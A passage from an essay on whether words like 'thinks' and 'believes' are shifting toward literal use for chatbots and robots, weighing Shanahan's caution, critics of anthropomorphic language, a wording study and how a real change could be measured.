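Some researchers are trying to stop the change. In Shanahan's example, Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, and her friend Bob and a chatbot both answer "Burundi". Bob can check his answer by looking at a map or arguing with someone who knows the region. The language model inside the chatbot only estimates which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but says nobody means it literally when they say an encyclopedia "knows" something.

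He doesn't object to people saying "my phone thinks we're in the car park", because nobody takes such remarks seriously enough to ask a device, such as a watch, to do better next time. Whether people would make that request is a useful test of whether they are speaking figuratively, but chatbots have made it harder to apply, because people do tell them to try again more carefully, and it sometimes works.

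Some readers took Shanahan to be saying that language models can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replies that he was giving advice about when to use the word "belief". He thinks the word was originally used in situations where someone finds something out and then acts or speaks differently. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. He says that less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies. This is a softer position than in his first paper, where he urged as much caution about robots that use language models as about chatbots.

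By this standard, the nursing robot is a good candidate for belief talk, because it goes to the drawer, finds it empty and changes what it says. Shanahan's advice therefore counts more against saying that chatbots believe things than against saying that robots do.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends another of his ideas, treating what a chatbot says about itself as role-play without ruling out that machines could have minds. That is reasonable advice about a chatbot that says "I believe", but it doesn't help a nurse explain why the robot drove to the wrong drawer, because the robot really did drive there.

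Ibrahim and Cheng object that human-like concepts can narrow research. If researchers describe a model as deceiving people, they may look for an intention to deceive and neglect the training data that led it to produce such text. If they assume that a model must reason in words because people do, they may overlook methods that let it reason directly with its internal numbers. But Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human-like concepts have been useful, and they want researchers to use them alongside concepts that aren't based on humans. Someone could follow this advice in research and still say in ordinary conversation that the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer.

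Other critics propose replacements, such as Glessmer's (2026) "model errors" for "model mistakes" and "the students used ChatGPT" for "ChatGPT assisted students". Cheng and colleagues suggest that conferences ask authors what they have done to avoid misleading human-like language. Such rules could slow the change in published research, where editors can enforce them. They would be harder to follow on a hospital ward, where a nurse could say that the robot's record of the pills is out of date only if she knew that it kept such a record.

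These critics generally assume that the wording affects what readers think of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people in the United States. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to their views on questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views did change, so the method could detect an effect.

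The result weakens the case for policing vocabulary, at least for a single reading. It also suggests that people can read that a machine "thinks" without concluding much from it, as one would expect if they took the word loosely. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants thought AI has beliefs, and years of exposure might have an effect that an hour doesn't.

### A seminar about the word "beliefs"

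In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), Jessica described a talk she had "more or less" overheard about how language models make medical decisions. When the speaker mentioned the models' reported beliefs, someone in the audience objected that models don't have beliefs as people do. The speaker offered "subjective distributions", but the audience objected that "subjective" implied experience. They also rejected "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations". Nobody objected to "pseudo-probability vectors", but the audience moved on to other terms, such as "scoring rule", and the speaker had only begun to state a finding when time ran out.

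The account is partly satire, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. In the comments, Jessica explained that the speaker was in a difficult position because "belief distribution" is the standard term in decision theory for the probabilities an agent reports. She had never seen anyone object to the term when the agent was imaginary and perfectly rational. One commenter replied that "belief" invites people to think of a language model as a person. Another pointed out that people described what chess programs "seem to assume" long before language models existed.

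The objections suggest that the technical sense of "belief" hasn't fully separated from the ordinary one, as the technical sense of "work" has in physics. Audiences still hear the everyday word, even when the speaker has a definition ready. Smolin and Wilder avoid some of this trouble by stating exactly what they mean by a degree of belief and testing whether it predicts a model's answers. The speaker's difficulty also supports Schwitzgebel's practical point, since the one substitute that drew no objection, "pseudo-probability vectors", is much more awkward to say than "beliefs".

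### What a real change would look like

A count of sentences in which robots "think" or "believe" something would rise as robots became more common, even if people talked about robots the same way as before. Researchers would have to divide that count by the total number of mentions of robots, and compare the same kinds of text over many years. They should also count only sentences that say *what* the robot believes, which would exclude "belief distribution" and most uses of "learn".

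Even a steep rise in this proportion wouldn't show that people meant the words literally. Financial reporters have called markets "nervous" for generations without concluding that markets feel anxious. A phrase can become so familiar that nobody notices it is a figure of speech, and people may then use it more often because it doesn't commit them to its literal meaning.

Denials are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject denied that it was an agent. If that figure fell, journalists might have come to accept that the models really do think. Or they might have stopped worrying that anyone would take the word "think" seriously, just as nobody bothers to point out that a phone doesn't really think it is in the car park.

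The forecast would have better support if people writing hospital incident reports and testifying in court, where they avoid figures of speech, began to say that a robot believed something. They would have to say it without quotation marks or "as if", and stand by the word when a lawyer questioned them. Sentences such as "the nurse and the robot both thought the pills were in the drawer", if they didn't sound like jokes, would also suggest that people were using one sense of "thought" for both, whereas "memory" now has separate senses for people and machines.

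The forecast would probably be wrong if capable robots had been common for decades and people still put "thinks" in quotation marks, or had settled on some other short word. It would also fail if only people who credited robots with feelings said that robots believed things, because Schwitzgebel expects the word to lose its connection with experience. Low counts of belief words applied to robots today are weak evidence either way, since few people yet work beside robots like the one in his example.

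The word "computer" has already completed a change of this kind. It once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and people said "electronic computer" when they meant a machine. They later dropped "electronic", much as Schwitzgebel expects them to drop his asterisk, and historians now have to call the people who did the calculations "human computers". If "believe" changed in the same way, speakers would eventually need an extra word, such as "consciously", to say about a nurse what "believes" alone conveys today.
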